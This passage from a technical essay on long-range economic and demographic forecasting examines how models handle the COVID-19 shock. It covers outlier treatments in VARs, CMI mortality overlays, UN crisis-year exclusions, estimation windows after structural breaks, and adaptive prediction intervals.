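With data up to April 2020, the model with constant volatility gave a central forecast for payroll growth in May of −136 log points at an annual rate, and its 68% interval a year ahead was at least 100 points wide. The central forecast for May was −18 points in the model with lasting volatility changes and −20 in the model with outliers, but the model with outliers had much narrower intervals.

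Carriero and colleagues also tried treating extreme monthly values as missing data, which removes them from the starting point of the forecast as well as from the estimation. They counted a value as extreme if it was more than five interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the data) from the median of its series. This rule did not flag the unemployment rate, despite its record rise. The method usually gave narrower intervals than the model with outliers. A version with a separate adjustment for every month since March 2020 gave even narrower ones.

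They then compared how much probability each model had given to what happened next, from March 2020 to February 2021. The model with large outliers did best. The missing-data version did far worse than even the standard model, because a narrow interval gives almost no probability to another extreme month. This supports Lenza and Primiceri's warning for the first year of the pandemic. Schorfheide and Song's result is consistent with this, because it shows that the extra width lasted too long, not that it was wrong from the start.

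In calmer times the choice made less difference. For forecasts made from 1975 to 2017, the full outlier model was about as accurate as the standard one up to a year ahead. At 24 months, its forecast distributions scored up to 15% better, and the missing-data version did nearly as well. From 1985 to 2007, an unusually calm period, the standard model fitted best.

Their 24-month results are more worrying for long-range work. At that horizon, the model with constant volatility often scored 20% to 25% better than the standard model, in which volatility changes are lasting. This is probably because, as with a wandering drift, changes that nothing reverses add up over time. Forecasters looking decades ahead should therefore be wary of methods in which one bad month raises volatility permanently, even if those methods do well over a few months.

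### How a shock changes the long-run path

Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, shows that leaving the pandemic data untreated can also distort long-run forecasts. He estimated quarterly US models with 6 and 20 series, first with data up to the end of 2019 and then with data up to early 2022. In the smaller model with constant volatility, the coefficient that links employment to its own value a quarter earlier changed from 1.28 to −0.12. With the pandemic data, the long-run forecast was that GDP would stagnate, whereas the models that allow for extreme observations predicted that growth would continue at about its old pace.

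In Hartwig's comparison, the data favoured treating the pandemic as a rare event over treating it as a lasting rise in volatility. When a model allowed for both, its volatility stayed almost flat through 2020 and the heavy tail accounted for the shock. The heavier tail still affects the forecast range, because it applies to every future quarter. The degrees of freedom, which set the thickness of the tail, were about 10 before the pandemic in Hartwig's models and about 5 afterwards in the larger ones. With 10, a surprise five times the usual scale occurs about once in 460 years of quarterly data, and with 5, about once in 60 years. This kind of model already raises the chance of future shocks, so adding a jump term for pandemics would count part of the risk twice.

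A shock can also affect the forecast through the prior. In models with many series, the prior usually pulls the coefficients towards simple values, with a strength that depends on how volatile each series has been. Including the pandemic data raised the estimated volatility of employment to 6.5 times its earlier value, which made the prior on its effects about 42 times tighter. The tighter prior weakened the estimated links between employment and prices, and the 20-series model then missed the rise in inflation in 2021. Hartwig recommends measuring volatility by the typical distance from the median, which a few extreme quarters barely change.

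However, in forecasts from early 2020 to early 2022, the distorted prior often predicted employment and GDP better than the robust one, because it damped the effects of the huge shocks that otherwise made the forecasts overshoot. This advantage is unlikely to continue once forecasts no longer start from those shocks.

Such a short test can settle little about forecast accuracy. In the model with 6 series and the robust prior, allowing for extreme observations cut the typical error in forecasting GDP one year ahead by about two-thirds, but assuming no change did better still. In the model with 20 series, the version without this allowance was as accurate at that horizon as most of the robust ones. Hartwig found the 20-series version of Lenza and Primiceri's model the most accurate overall, but he describes the comparison as suggestive.

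The number of series also helps to explain the dispute over width. In Hartwig's 6-series version of the Lenza and Primiceri model, volatility decayed slowly after the spring of 2020, and the intervals became extremely wide. In the 20-series version, volatility fell back to a moderate level at once, because many of the added series had already returned to normal. The estimated decay depends on which series are included, so a forecaster should check it by adding and removing series before trusting the width.

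### Removing the pandemic with health data

Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, argues that the pandemic should be treated as a health event that added a new source of variation to economic data, not as a large economic shock. Standard outlier rules handle this variation poorly. Without adjustment, a widely used index of US economic activity would have been 19 standard deviations below its mean in March 2020, compared with 4 in the 2008 crisis. The usual outlier correction would still leave it 13 below.

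Ng's method uses monthly figures for hospital admissions, positive tests and deaths. For each economic series, she estimates how much of its movement since March 2020 is associated with these figures, subtracts that part and estimates the economic model from the rest. She tried four versions that make different assumptions about March and April 2020, when lockdowns and the spread of the virus overlapped.

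After this correction, the estimated effects of ordinary economic shocks looked much as they had before 2020. The effects of the pandemic itself were much larger but disappeared sooner. The strength of the approach is that the pandemic's effect fades according to observed events rather than at an assumed rate. But Ng had less than a year of pandemic data, and the four versions gave clearly different responses to shocks.

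Predicting income with this method also requires a forecast of the virus. This is a serious difficulty over a few months but matters less over 50 years, provided the health figures go to zero. The method then gives the same central forecast as a separate layer that fades completely, and it has the same weakness, since its range does not allow for a future pandemic.

### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Later work has not settled on one method. *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) lets users either leave the figures for 2020 and 2021 as they are, or treat those for the real economy, such as industrial production, as missing and fill them in from financial data and prices. It offers both options because removing the period as a set of isolated outliers could discard information about the present state of the economy.

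*Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) combines several of the methods. It keeps the coefficients estimated from data up to the end of 2019, extracts one common pandemic component from what they leave unexplained in 2020 and 2021, and then applies a quarterly version of Lenza and Primiceri's volatility step. The forecaster can judge the two adjustments separately because the component moves the centre of the forecast and the volatility step changes its width.

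The most recent comparison, *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026), evaluates 19 models of 10 quarterly series on forecasts that start in the last quarter of 2020, so every model's first estimation sample included the worst quarter of the pandemic. Models with heavy-tailed surprises did better than those with normal ones at both horizons tested. One model used the Lenza and Primiceri treatment, but it belonged to a group that did worse on average for reasons unrelated to the pandemic, so its results are weak evidence about the treatment.

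This agrees with Hartwig and with Carriero and colleagues that heavy tails are a good default when a forecaster cannot say in advance which quarters will be extreme. It doesn't show that heavy tails are right for forecasts of several decades. Carriero and colleagues stopped at 24 months and Hartwig compared errors only up to a year ahead, so the case for any treatment at longer horizons depends on reasoning about growth and noise, as in the table for the imaginary country.

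### Five years of revisions to a mortality model

British actuaries have had to decide how to treat the pandemic years in a model that pension schemes and insurers use to estimate how long their members will live. The Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), a research body owned by the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, publishes this model of future death rates for England and Wales almost every year.

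The model starts from the current yearly fall in death rates, which it estimates from about 40 years of data, and moves gradually to a long-term rate that the user chooses. The pandemic years affect the estimate of the current fall. According to CMI figures, age-adjusted death rates were about 10% above their 2015–2019 average in 2020, 4% above in 2021 and 1% above in 2022. They were about equal to that average in 2023, then 4% below in 2024 and 6% below in 2025.

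The pandemic made the trend over the latest five years a poor guide to the next decade, first too low and then too high. The average yearly improvement was about 0.5% for the five-year periods ending in 2015 to 2019. It was negative for those ending in 2020 to 2022, because they ended in or near the pandemic, and about 3% for 2020–2025, because that period began at the worst point.

The 2020 version of the model introduced weights to deal with this. The versions from 2020 to 2023 gave no weight to data for 2020 and 2021, and less than full weight to data for 2022 and 2023 once they were available. The projections were smooth and gave reasonable life expectancies, but they did not describe what had happened to death rates during the pandemic.

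In June 2025 the CMI changed its method. According to CMI (2025), the new version, CMI_2024, gives every year full weight and adds an "overlay" for the pandemic on top of the underlying death rates. The overlay peaks in 2020 and halves every year, so 6% of it is left in 2024 and 3% in 2025. The underlying trend then follows the data from every year, except for the part that the overlay explains.

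Life expectancy at age 65 rose by about three months for men and two weeks for women compared with the previous version. The CMI attributes the rise to its decision to also allow trends to differ more by age, so the rise does not measure the effect of replacing weights with an overlay. Death rates at pension ages had reached record lows, while those at younger working ages remained above their recent average.

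The overlay worked less well when CMI (2025) applied it to US men in a later post. Excess deaths in the United States were about as high in 2021 as in 2020, so an effect that halves after the first year left part of the 2021 deaths unexplained. The model assigned those deaths to the underlying trend, which rose in 2021 and then fell again. The fit improved when the overlay stayed at its full level for two years before halving, and users can now set the schedule themselves.

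The table compares these two schedules with the curve Liu and Zhou estimated for the group of causes that includes COVID-19 in the United States. The figures are percentages of the 2020 effect.

| Year | CMI overlay for the UK | CMI illustration for US men | Liu and Zhou, US deaths in the COVID-19 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2021 | 50 | 100 | 132 |
| 2022 | 25 | 50 | 65 |
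| 2023 | 13 | 25 | 17 |

The last column covers one group of causes and the others cover all deaths, so the levels need not agree. But neither of the US columns falls in 2021. A layer keeps a shock out of the trend only if the layer's shape is about right, and forecasters won't know the shape of the next pandemic when they need it. Dropping the shock years avoids this problem but also discards any information they contain about the trend.

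CMI (2026) kept the method for the next version, CMI_2025, which came out in March 2026 with one more year of data. Life expectancy at 65 rose by a further eight weeks for men and six weeks for women because death rates in 2025 were low. This was the first update since the pandemic to reflect new data alone. Life expectancy at 65 in CMI_2024 was about 20 months lower than in the first version, from 2009, so the revisions since the pandemic are small compared with those that followed the slower improvement in mortality after 2011.

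These life expectancies are single figures without ranges. The overlay therefore helps place the centre of a forecast, but a pension fund still has to decide how wide a range to put around it.

### The UN's crisis years

The United Nations publishes ranges, and it treats crises differently when estimating the past than when projecting the future. For the past, the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) accounts for about 7,300 crisis-years, each a year in which a country or territory had deaths from wars, famines, epidemics or natural disasters. They make up 41% of all country-years since 1950, counting territories, although many involve few deaths. In total they account for about 66 million deaths: 20.5 million from conflicts, 20.6 million from famines, 6.5 million from natural disasters and 18.5 million from COVID-19. Where registration of deaths is incomplete,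 the UN adds the estimated crisis deaths to its estimate of normal mortality.

The UN projects women's life expectancy as a random walk around an expected yearly gain that depends on the level already reached, as in Susmann and Alkema's model. It then subtracts a projected gap between the sexes to get men's life expectancy. According to a footnote in the UN's methodology report, the model leaves out 2020 and 2021 for every country, but according to a later passage, the excluded period is 2020 to 2023.

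A forecaster who drops the years of a temporary shock should drop the rebound too. If the model left out the years of falling life expectancy but kept the years of recovery, the recovery would look like unusually fast progress. Suppose life expectancy fell by 1.5 years more than expected in one year and regained the loss in another. Leaving out only the fall would raise the average annual gain over 73 years by about 0.02 years, which would add about a year to the forecast of life expectancy 50 years ahead.

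In its central projection, the UN assumes that life expectancy in every country returned to its pre-pandemic path in 2024. Dowd and colleagues found that most high-income countries were still below their earlier trend that year. The UN's expected path comes from a different model, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the UN's assumption looks optimistic for high-income countries. The UN also does not widen the projection's range to allow for a slower recovery.

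The UN made a separate adjustment for five countries and territories, including Türkiye, Syria and Palestine, where a crisis affected the starting level in 2023. Because a random walk would have carried that year's low level forward for too long, the UN set a gradual recovery over 2024 and 2025 and shifted all the simulated paths in proportion. This again moves the centre of the forecast but leaves its relative width unchanged, although the next two years were probably less certain in these places than in almost any others.

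Leaving the pandemic out of the fit also keeps it from inflating the estimate of year-to-year variation. As a simplified example, suppose yearly gains in a country with low volatility normally have a standard deviation of 0.2 years, and the same fall of 1.5 years is followed by a full recovery. If the forecaster includes both years, the standard deviation over 73 years rises to 0.32. The half-width of the 80% interval 50 years ahead then grows from 1.8 to 2.9 years, even though the shock left no lasting effect. A random walk treats the fall and the recovery as two separate permanent changes, so a temporary shock widens the long-range interval far more than it should.

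The UN therefore had good reason to leave the years out, and incomplete data gave it another. By March 2024, only 106 countries, with 35% of the world's deaths in 2020, had nearly complete registration by age and sex for that year, and only five had it for 2023. But the resulting 80% and 95% intervals are hard to interpret, because they include the noise from most earlier crises since 1950 and not from the only crisis in the record that struck nearly every country at once. They also leave out changes of more than five years of life expectancy in a single year, which the UN classifies as outliers.

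Adding an allowance for a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 to these intervals therefore double-counts little of the risk, unlike adding one for wars or famines. The pandemic allowance should apply to many countries at the same time.

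## Holding to the model's structure or following the newest data

Even after a forecaster has dealt with the shock years themselves, growth in later years may average less than it did before. The forecaster can keep the long-run average or switch to the average of the latest years. Keeping the long-run average makes the forecast steady, but if average growth has changed, the forecast will miss in the same direction for years. Switching lets the forecast adapt, but also makes it move with every run of good or bad luck.

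The trade-off has an exact form. The expected squared error of an estimated growth rate is the sum of two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the estimate's average error. Variance measures how much the estimate moves because of noise in the data. If growth has changed, including data from before the change adds bias but reduces variance.

### How much old data to keep

Suppose average growth in the imaginary country changed by 0.5 points at a known date, yearly noise is still 2 points, and the record covers 100 years in all. With *n* years of data since the change, the average over the whole record has

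mean squared error = ((100 − *n*)/100 × 0.5)² + 2²/100

while the average over the years since the change has no bias and a variance of 2²/*n*.

Ten years after the change, the 90 old years pull the whole-record average off by 0.45 points. This contributes 0.20 to the expected squared error, and noise adds 0.04, for a total of 0.24. The average of the ten new years alone has an expected squared error of 0.40, so the whole record is still the better choice, even though the forecaster knows that most of it is out of date. In a forecast of income 50 years ahead, the typical error is 25 points from the whole-record average and 32 points from the ten-year average.

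| Years since the change | All 100 years | Only the years since the change | Best single window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.27 (all 100 years) |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 (latest 50 years) |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 (latest 33 years) |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 (latest 60 years) |

The two estimates are equally accurate 20 years after the change, and from then until year 80 the estimate from the new data alone is more accurate. Once more than 80 of the 100 years lie after the change, the few old years do so little harm that including them helps again, very slightly. When the change is larger, the new data become more accurate sooner, after about four years for a change of 1 point. When the change is less than 0.4 points, the whole century gives the more accurate estimate no matter how long ago growth changed.

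The best window in the table always includes some years from before the change. Adding one such year improves the estimate whenever the change is smaller than a single year's noise, which is nearly always true of economic growth.

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) proves a general version of this for regression models. The best share of old data is larger when the change is small or recent, or when the noise increased at the same time, as it often does in a crisis. If yearly noise in the example had doubled to 4 points at the change, the ten new years alone would give a mean squared error of 1.6, compared with 0.25 for the whole record. If only the noise has changed, the forecaster should use all the data to estimate the average but only the new data to set the width of the interval. *Finite sample forecast properties and window length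 under breaks in cointegrated systems* extends the case for using old data to models in which several series share a long-run relationship.

In practice, forecasters don't know when growth changed or by how much. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 5,000 histories for each of several kinds of change and compared forecasting methods. When nothing had changed, using the full record was best, and the methods that ignored break dates lost only 2% or 3% of accuracy. After small changes, it was best to average the forecasts from many different data windows without estimating a date. After large changes, it was better to estimate the date first, but the estimate could be far off. When a large change came in year 75 of 100, the average estimate was year 62.

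These results are for forecasts one step ahead, and they assume no further change before the outcome. That assumption is much harder to defend over 50 years, so a forecaster who has chosen a window still needs to simulate future trend breaks.

### Why a shifted average does the most damage

Forecasting models contain many errors, but most of them do not push forecasts in one direction. Suppose part of any departure from average growth carries over into the next year:

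next year's growth = 2 + φ × (this year's growth − 2) + noise

If the true φ is 0.2 and the forecaster uses 0.5, the forecasts are less accurate than they could be, but too high about as often as too low. If the forecaster correctly uses 0.2 but average growth falls from 2 to 1.5, the forecast for the next year averages 1.9, which is 0.4 points too high. This average error continues every year until the forecaster revises the assumed average growth of 2. A forecast of the level 50 years ahead is almost 25 points too high on average.

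The economist David Hendry has long argued that shifts of this kind are the main cause of systematic forecast failure. Most economic models are equilibrium-correction models, in which a series returns to a long-run average or to a fixed relationship with other series. When the average itself shifts, the forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data (Hendry 2005). Suppose income in the imaginary country falls permanently to 10 points below its old line, and the model is built so that an eighth of any gap closes each year. The model predicts growth of 3.25 points instead of 2. Growth is actually 2, so the gap stays at 10 points and the next forecast is 3.25 again.

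### Correcting the forecast after a miss

Forecasters can protect themselves against this without knowing what has changed. An intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. A differenced model predicts the change in growth instead of growth itself, so the long-run average drops out. If growth in one year doesn't depend on growth in earlier years, both methods forecast that next year's growth will equal this year's.

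The correction adds variance, as Hendry acknowledges. When average growth is 2 and nothing has changed, the uncorrected forecast has an average squared error of 4, all of it from next year's noise. The corrected forecast also contains this year's noise, so its average squared error is 8. The correction therefore improves accuracy on average only if average growth has shifted by more than 2 points. Correcting by the average of the last ten errors adds much less variance. The average squared error without a shift is 4.4, and the correction improves accuracy on average for any shift of more than 0.63 points that is at least ten years old. Castle and Clements, in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, derive the biases and variances of several such devices for a range of problems, including measurement errors, one-off disturbances and unexpected shifts.

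In a long-range forecast, a mistaken correction to the growth rate does far more damage than a mistaken correction to the level. Starting from today's income instead of the old trend line corrects the level. If today's figure is wrong by 3 points, the forecast for year 50 is also wrong by 3 points. An error of 2 points in the growth rate, the size of ordinary noise, grows to 100 points by year 50. After a crisis year with growth of −8 percent, a differenced model that extrapolated that rate for 50 years would take income from $40,000 to less than $700. Correcting the level quickly therefore carries little risk, while correcting growth by the latest error makes sense only for forecasts a year or two ahead.

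Jennifer Castle, Jurgen Doornik and Hendry have drawn up ten principles for forecasting after shifts, which Climate Econometrics' *Forecasting Challenges* introduces for general readers. Their advice includes dampening trends, averaging several forecasts, with one from a robust device such as a differenced model, and re-estimating after a failure.

Their economic test used output per worker in the United Kingdom. Allowing for the growth of capital, they estimate that the trend rose by 1.3% a year from 1957 and hardly at all from 2005. In one-year forecasts for 2008–2017, a model with one constant trend since 1860 had errors more than 60% larger than a model that included the trend changes. But in 2007 the model with trend changes had only one observation after the latest change, and its forecasts for 2008 and 2009 were poor. Without those two years, its typical error fell from 3 to 1.13.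 A differenced model and a method that averages three simple forecasts with damped trends both did better. The comparison favours the model with trend changes, because Castle and her co-authors located the changes using data up to 2017.

They forecast daily carbon dioxide emissions in 2020, when pandemic lockdowns cut travel. The differenced model had the smallest errors one day ahead, but the averaging method was mostly better a week ahead. Combining the two, with less weight on the differenced model at longer horizons, often nearly halved that model's error. Their short-range forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were very good early in the pandemic, when little else was available. In 2021 the same forecasts missed the slowdown in deaths that vaccination brought, which anyone following the news could have expected.

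None of these tests covers forecasts more than a year ahead. They are good evidence for restarting a forecast from the latest level, but they show little about how quickly to revise a growth rate for the next half-century.

### Assumption drag and its opposite

In 1978 the political scientist William Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for the habit of keeping an assumption after the data have moved away from it. A forecaster who mistakes a new trend for a random fluctuation makes large errors, which shrink only after the forecaster accepts the change.

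The UN's 1973 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.49 billion, about 400 million above the later estimate. The UN expected fertility to fall from 4.7 children per woman in the late 1960s to 3.3 in the late 1990s, but it fell to 2.8. Forecasts of life expectancy in 14 European countries were more than three years too low on average at a horizon of 20 years. Professional forecasters in the United States overestimated government bond yields for 25 years, and the OBR's forecasts of UK productivity were badly wrong for 15. Forecasters made the same mistake with the former Soviet Union by assuming in every round that life expectancy there would rise.

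The opposite mistake is to take a crisis for a new trend. A Kalman filter that tracks growth can do this after a single bad year, as in the example where the 50-year forecast fell by 48 points. The CMI at first gave the pandemic years no weight to avoid this mistake. A forecaster who makes it repeatedly will tend to forecast too low after a bad year and too high after a good one, whereas assumption drag produces errors in one direction.

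A long-range forecaster cannot wait decades to see the errors, but can look at the revisions. If each new forecast for 2070 is lower than the last, the forecaster is probably accepting a change too slowly. If the forecasts go down one year and back up the next, the forecaster is probably following noise. Good forecasts should show neither pattern, because a forecaster who can predict the next revision should already have made it. A short run of revisions proves little, however, since four independent revisions, each equally likely to go up or down, will all go the same way one time in eight.

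### Widening the interval after misses

A forecaster can also leave the central forecast alone and let recent misses set the width of the interval. Like the National Research Council's intervals, conformal prediction relies on future errors resembling past ones. It makes a 90% interval as wide as it would have had to be to contain 90% of earlier outcomes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that condition by adjusting the percentage after every outcome:

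next miss rate = current miss rate + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the share of misses that the forecaster promises, such as 10%. The last term is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside its interval and 0 if it fell inside. The forecaster uses the miss rate on the left to set the next interval, so a lower rate means a wider interval. The step size γ controls how fast that rate changes.

With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, a miss lowers the rate from 10% to 9.55% and a hit raises it from 10% to 10.05%, so one miss and nine hits cancel out. With a larger γ, the rate adjusts faster but can overshoot. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row push the rate from 10% to below zero, and the interval then covers every possible value.

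Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. For the shares of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, ordinary intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones kept their coverage close to 90%. Gibbs and Candès also proved that the share of misses approaches the target in the long run for any sequence of data. With a step of 0.005, the share after *T* forecasts differs from the target by at most about 181/*T*. This bound is 3.6 percentage points after 5,000 trading days, or about 20 years, but 181 percentage points after 100 yearly forecasts, which is too large to guarantee anything.

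This problem is much worse for a forecast 30 years ahead, because the outcome isn't known for 30 years. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) notes that the updates must then rely on outdated information. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that with a delay of 30 steps the rule splits into 30 separate sequences, each updating once every 30 steps. The guarantee becomes 30 times weaker. With yearly data, it would take more than 100,000 years to guarantee a share of misses within 5 percentage points of the promised share.

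A century of outcomes gives each sequence only three or four updates. Even if all of them were misses, the forecaster would end up with a 92% interval instead of a 90% one, which is about 6% wider if the errors are normally distributed.

Late feedback can still help if errors persist for longer than the delay. El Halabi and Brandt measure this by dividing the delay by the time the dependence between errors takes to fade. In their simulations with errors that carry over from one step to the next, this ratio explained the intervals' performance well. Suppose half of any departure in the imaginary country's growth disappears in 20 years. Only 35% is left after 30 years, so a miss today is weak evidence about the error in a 30-year forecast made today. If half disappears in 100 years, 81% is left after 30 years and the miss is much more informative, though it is still a single observation.

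*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts (2022)* presents a later method that adapts to changes in the size of the shifts, so the forecaster does not need to know that size beforehand. The wait for outcomes is just as long. A long-range forecaster could instead apply the rule to one-year forecasts, where feedback is prompt. That would keep the estimate of yearly noise up to date, but the forecaster would learn even less about whether the trend wanders than from a ten-year backtest.

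### A slow interval in 2020 and 2022

Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, show how intervals based on past errors behaved in two shocks. They start from the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of growth and inflation for the current and next year. For each country, they rank the last 11 errors by absolute size, from smallest to largest. They use the size of the sixth error as the half-width of the 50% interval and the size of the ninth as the half-width of the 80% interval.

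The two largest errors therefore never set the width. When a huge new error arrives, the interval can widen only as far as the next-largest error, whether the new one is 3 points or 30. The width reflects the size of the bad errors only after three very bad years out of 11. An interval based on the average squared error would have reacted at once, because a single error of 10 points in 11 years makes the typical error at least 3 points, even if the other ten forecasts were perfect.

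Over 2013–2023 as a whole, the intervals contained close to the stated share of outcomes. The table shows the percentage of outcomes that fell within the 80% intervals in 2020–2023, alongside the result for a simple autoregression. The autoregression predicts each series from its own recent past and also bases its intervals on past errors.

| Forecast made in | Growth, IMF-based | Growth, autoregression | Inflation, IMF-based | Inflation, autoregression |
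|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn of the same year | 44 | 76 | 64 | 60 |
| Spring of the same year | 56 | 64 | 40 | 48 |
| Autumn of the year before | 36 | 64 | 36 | 48 |
| Spring of the year before | 40 | 44 | 24 | 64 |

The slow reaction was right for growth but wrong for inflation. The growth error in 2020 was extreme, but later errors were moderate, so sharply widening the intervals would have made them needlessly wide. Despite their low coverage, the IMF-based growth intervals had better interval scores than the alternatives at three of the four horizons. After the 2022 inflation shock, narrow intervals did poorly. For forecasts made in the spring of the year before the target year, the IMF-based 80% interval scored 19.6, compared with 10.0 for the autoregression (lower is better).

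Becker and colleagues warn against judging a method only by its extreme years, since a forecaster who always predicted disaster would look good in those years. The seven countries also went through the same two shocks, so they are not independent tests. It is still unclear whether inflation errors have become permanently larger, because the data end in 2023. The researchers have registered in advance how they will evaluate their new forecasts in 2029.

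Becker and colleagues also tried keeping the direction of past errors, so that an interval could lean to one side. After the large misses of 2008, the 80% intervals for growth in 2010 leaned towards low growth in five of the seven countries, in effect extrapolating the crisis. Growth that year was mostly above the forecasts, and they chose to ignore the direction of past errors.

### Combining slow and fast forecasts

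A forecaster cannot know at the time whether a slow or a fast reaction is right, which is a reason to average the two forecasts. In the example with a change of 0.5 points, the error of the whole-record average is mainly bias, while the error of the average since the change is entirely noise. Their midpoint has half the bias and much less noise. Ten years after the change, the midpoint has a mean squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.24 for the whole-record average and 0.40 for the average since the change. After 20 years it has 0.12, compared with 0.20 for each of the others. At both points, its error is also lower than that of the best single window. For the first five years after the change, however, the whole-record average is more accurate than the midpoint. After one year its mean squared error is 0.29, compared with 1.09 for the midpoint, because half of the midpoint then depends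 on a single year's growth.

The evidence from real forecasts is similar but weaker. Becker and colleagues averaged their IMF-based intervals with those of two time-series models. Of the alternatives to the IMF-based method, this average did best overall, and it performed about as well as that method alone. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models (2025)*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga tested a new candidate for the fast forecast, models trained on millions of unrelated time series. When forecasting New Zealand's growth, these models lost accuracy during sudden shocks, as others did, but regained it sooner than classical models.

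When the forecast is a range, it matters how the forecaster combines the slow and fast forecasts. Suppose the slow forecast for year 50 is centred on 100 points and the fast one, which assumes growth of 1.5 points, on 75. Both have a standard deviation of 14. Averaging the ends of the two 90% intervals, as Becker and colleagues do, gives 64 to 111. That interval is only as wide as each original, even though the two forecasts' centres are 25 points apart. Giving each forecast an even chance of being right gives 57 to 118. The second method is better for long horizons, because disagreement about the trend is a large part of the uncertainty.

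A drift that returns slowly to its long-run average also combines the two. The forecaster follows recent growth for the next few years and the long-run average later on. If annual growth has dropped by 0.5 points and half of the remaining gap closes every 20 years, the forecast level for year 50 falls by 12 points. It would fall by 25 if the forecaster treated the drop as permanent and not at all if the forecaster ignored it.

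### Horizon and purpose

A forecast for a year or two ahead depends mostly on the current level of income or mortality, which the newest data show, because an error in the growth rate has little time to build up. Ten years after the change in the example, the typical error of a one-year forecast is 2.06 points with the whole-record average and 2.10 with the recent average. For a 50-year forecast, the typical errors are 28 and 35 points, so the choice of average matters far more.

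A longer horizon does not by itself favour either the long-run average or the newest data. If the change in growth is permanent, both errors grow in proportion to the horizon, so the two estimates still tie at 20 years. The case for holding to the long-run average over 50 years depends on recent departures fading or another change offsetting them. A forecaster who expects neither should weigh old and new data as they would for next year's forecast.

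Stability also has practical value. A forecaster who uses only the latest ten years of data would change the 50-year forecast by about 14 points in a typical year from ordinary noise alone. With the latest 100 years, the typical change is 1.4 points. A pension scheme that sets contributions for decades cannot use a forecast that moves by 14 points a year. A finance ministry that rewrites its budget every year can adjust to revisions more easily, and it loses more when a forecast is slow to reflect a real change.

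One of the two errors may also do more harm than the other. If a pension scheme holds to an old trend while its members start living longer, the shortfall grows every year and the scheme has less time to correct it. If the scheme follows a run of low-mortality years that turns out to be noise, it collects too much for a while and can lower contributions later. The scheme therefore has reason to respond to falling death rates sooner than mean squared error alone would justify, and to rising ones more slowly.

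## Expert judgement in setting and revising the range

Some of the numbers a long-range forecast needs cannot come from data. Müller and colleagues had to assume how far global growth typically departs from its long-run average, and users of the CMI's mortality model choose the long-term rate of improvement. A century of data contains only one or two examples of century-long change, and none of unprecedented events. Some forecasters therefore ask specialists for probabilities and combine the answers with a statistical model.

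Expert judgement can widen or narrow the range. In two projections to the year 2300, made for the same purpose, demographers' advice widened the range for population and economists' answers narrowed the range for income.

### World population in 2300

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so anyone estimating the damage from an extra ton needs projections of population and income far beyond 2100. For this reason Raftery and Ševčíková (2023), in *Probabilistic population forecasting*, extended the UN's method, which simulates births, deaths and migration in every country, by 200 years. Over that period the projected population depends mostly on the total fertility rate, the number of children per woman, which has to be about 2.1 to keep a population stable.

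*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes how nine demographers reviewed the model's first results in 2018. The 95% interval for world fertility in 2300 ran from 1.66 to 2.23. The panel agreed that this was too narrow and that the lower end in particular was too high, and suggested lowering it to 1.2. According to *Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater, 2023), one of their reasons was that many countries already have fertility below 1.66, including South Korea at about 0.8.

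Raftery and Ševčíková responded by adding a worldwide random walk to the fertility model. It moves fertility in every country at once, so its effect does not cancel out in the world average. They also assumed that world fertility would not fall below 1.2 or stay there for long. At 1.2 the population shrinks by about 40% per generation and by 98% in two centuries, and they thought people would act before that happened.

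Ignoring changes in life expectancy, six generations at a fertility rate of 1.66 would reduce the population to about 24% of its starting size, while six at 1.2 would reduce it to about 3%.

The final forecast has a median of 11.1 billion people in 2100, 10.4 billion in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300. The 95% interval for 2300, 2.3 to 25.8 billion, includes no separate allowance for catastrophes. Raftery and Ševčíková left out climate change and related disasters because they saw too little scientific agreement about the effects. Past wars and epidemics affect the interval only through the variation in life expectancy that the UN's method measures. The low end of 2.3 billion therefore results from generations of small families, without any mass deaths.

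Other projections to 2300 have given wider ranges. UN scenarios from 2004 ran from 2.3 to 36.4 billion people. Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov, in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, projected a world population of 2.3 to 2.9 billion by 2200 if fertility everywhere settled near 1.5, and 33 to 37 billion if it settled near 2.5. Rennert and colleagues attribute such extremes partly to the assumption that all countries move together. This is fair, but the worldwide random walk makes a milder version of the same assumption, and its strength comes from the panel's figure of 1.2. If the panel had said 1.4, the published interval would have been narrower, and no data could have shown which figure was better.

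### Income over one century and three

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, asked economists for their ranges and compared them with the results of a statistical method. For world output per person from 2010 to 2100, they report median growth of about 2% a year with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the distribution is normal, its 90% interval runs from 0.2% to 3.8% a year, which would multiply output per person by between 1.2 and 30 by 2100. This was much more uncertainty than climate studies had assumed, and it implied a chance of more than 35% that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in the most severe standard scenario.

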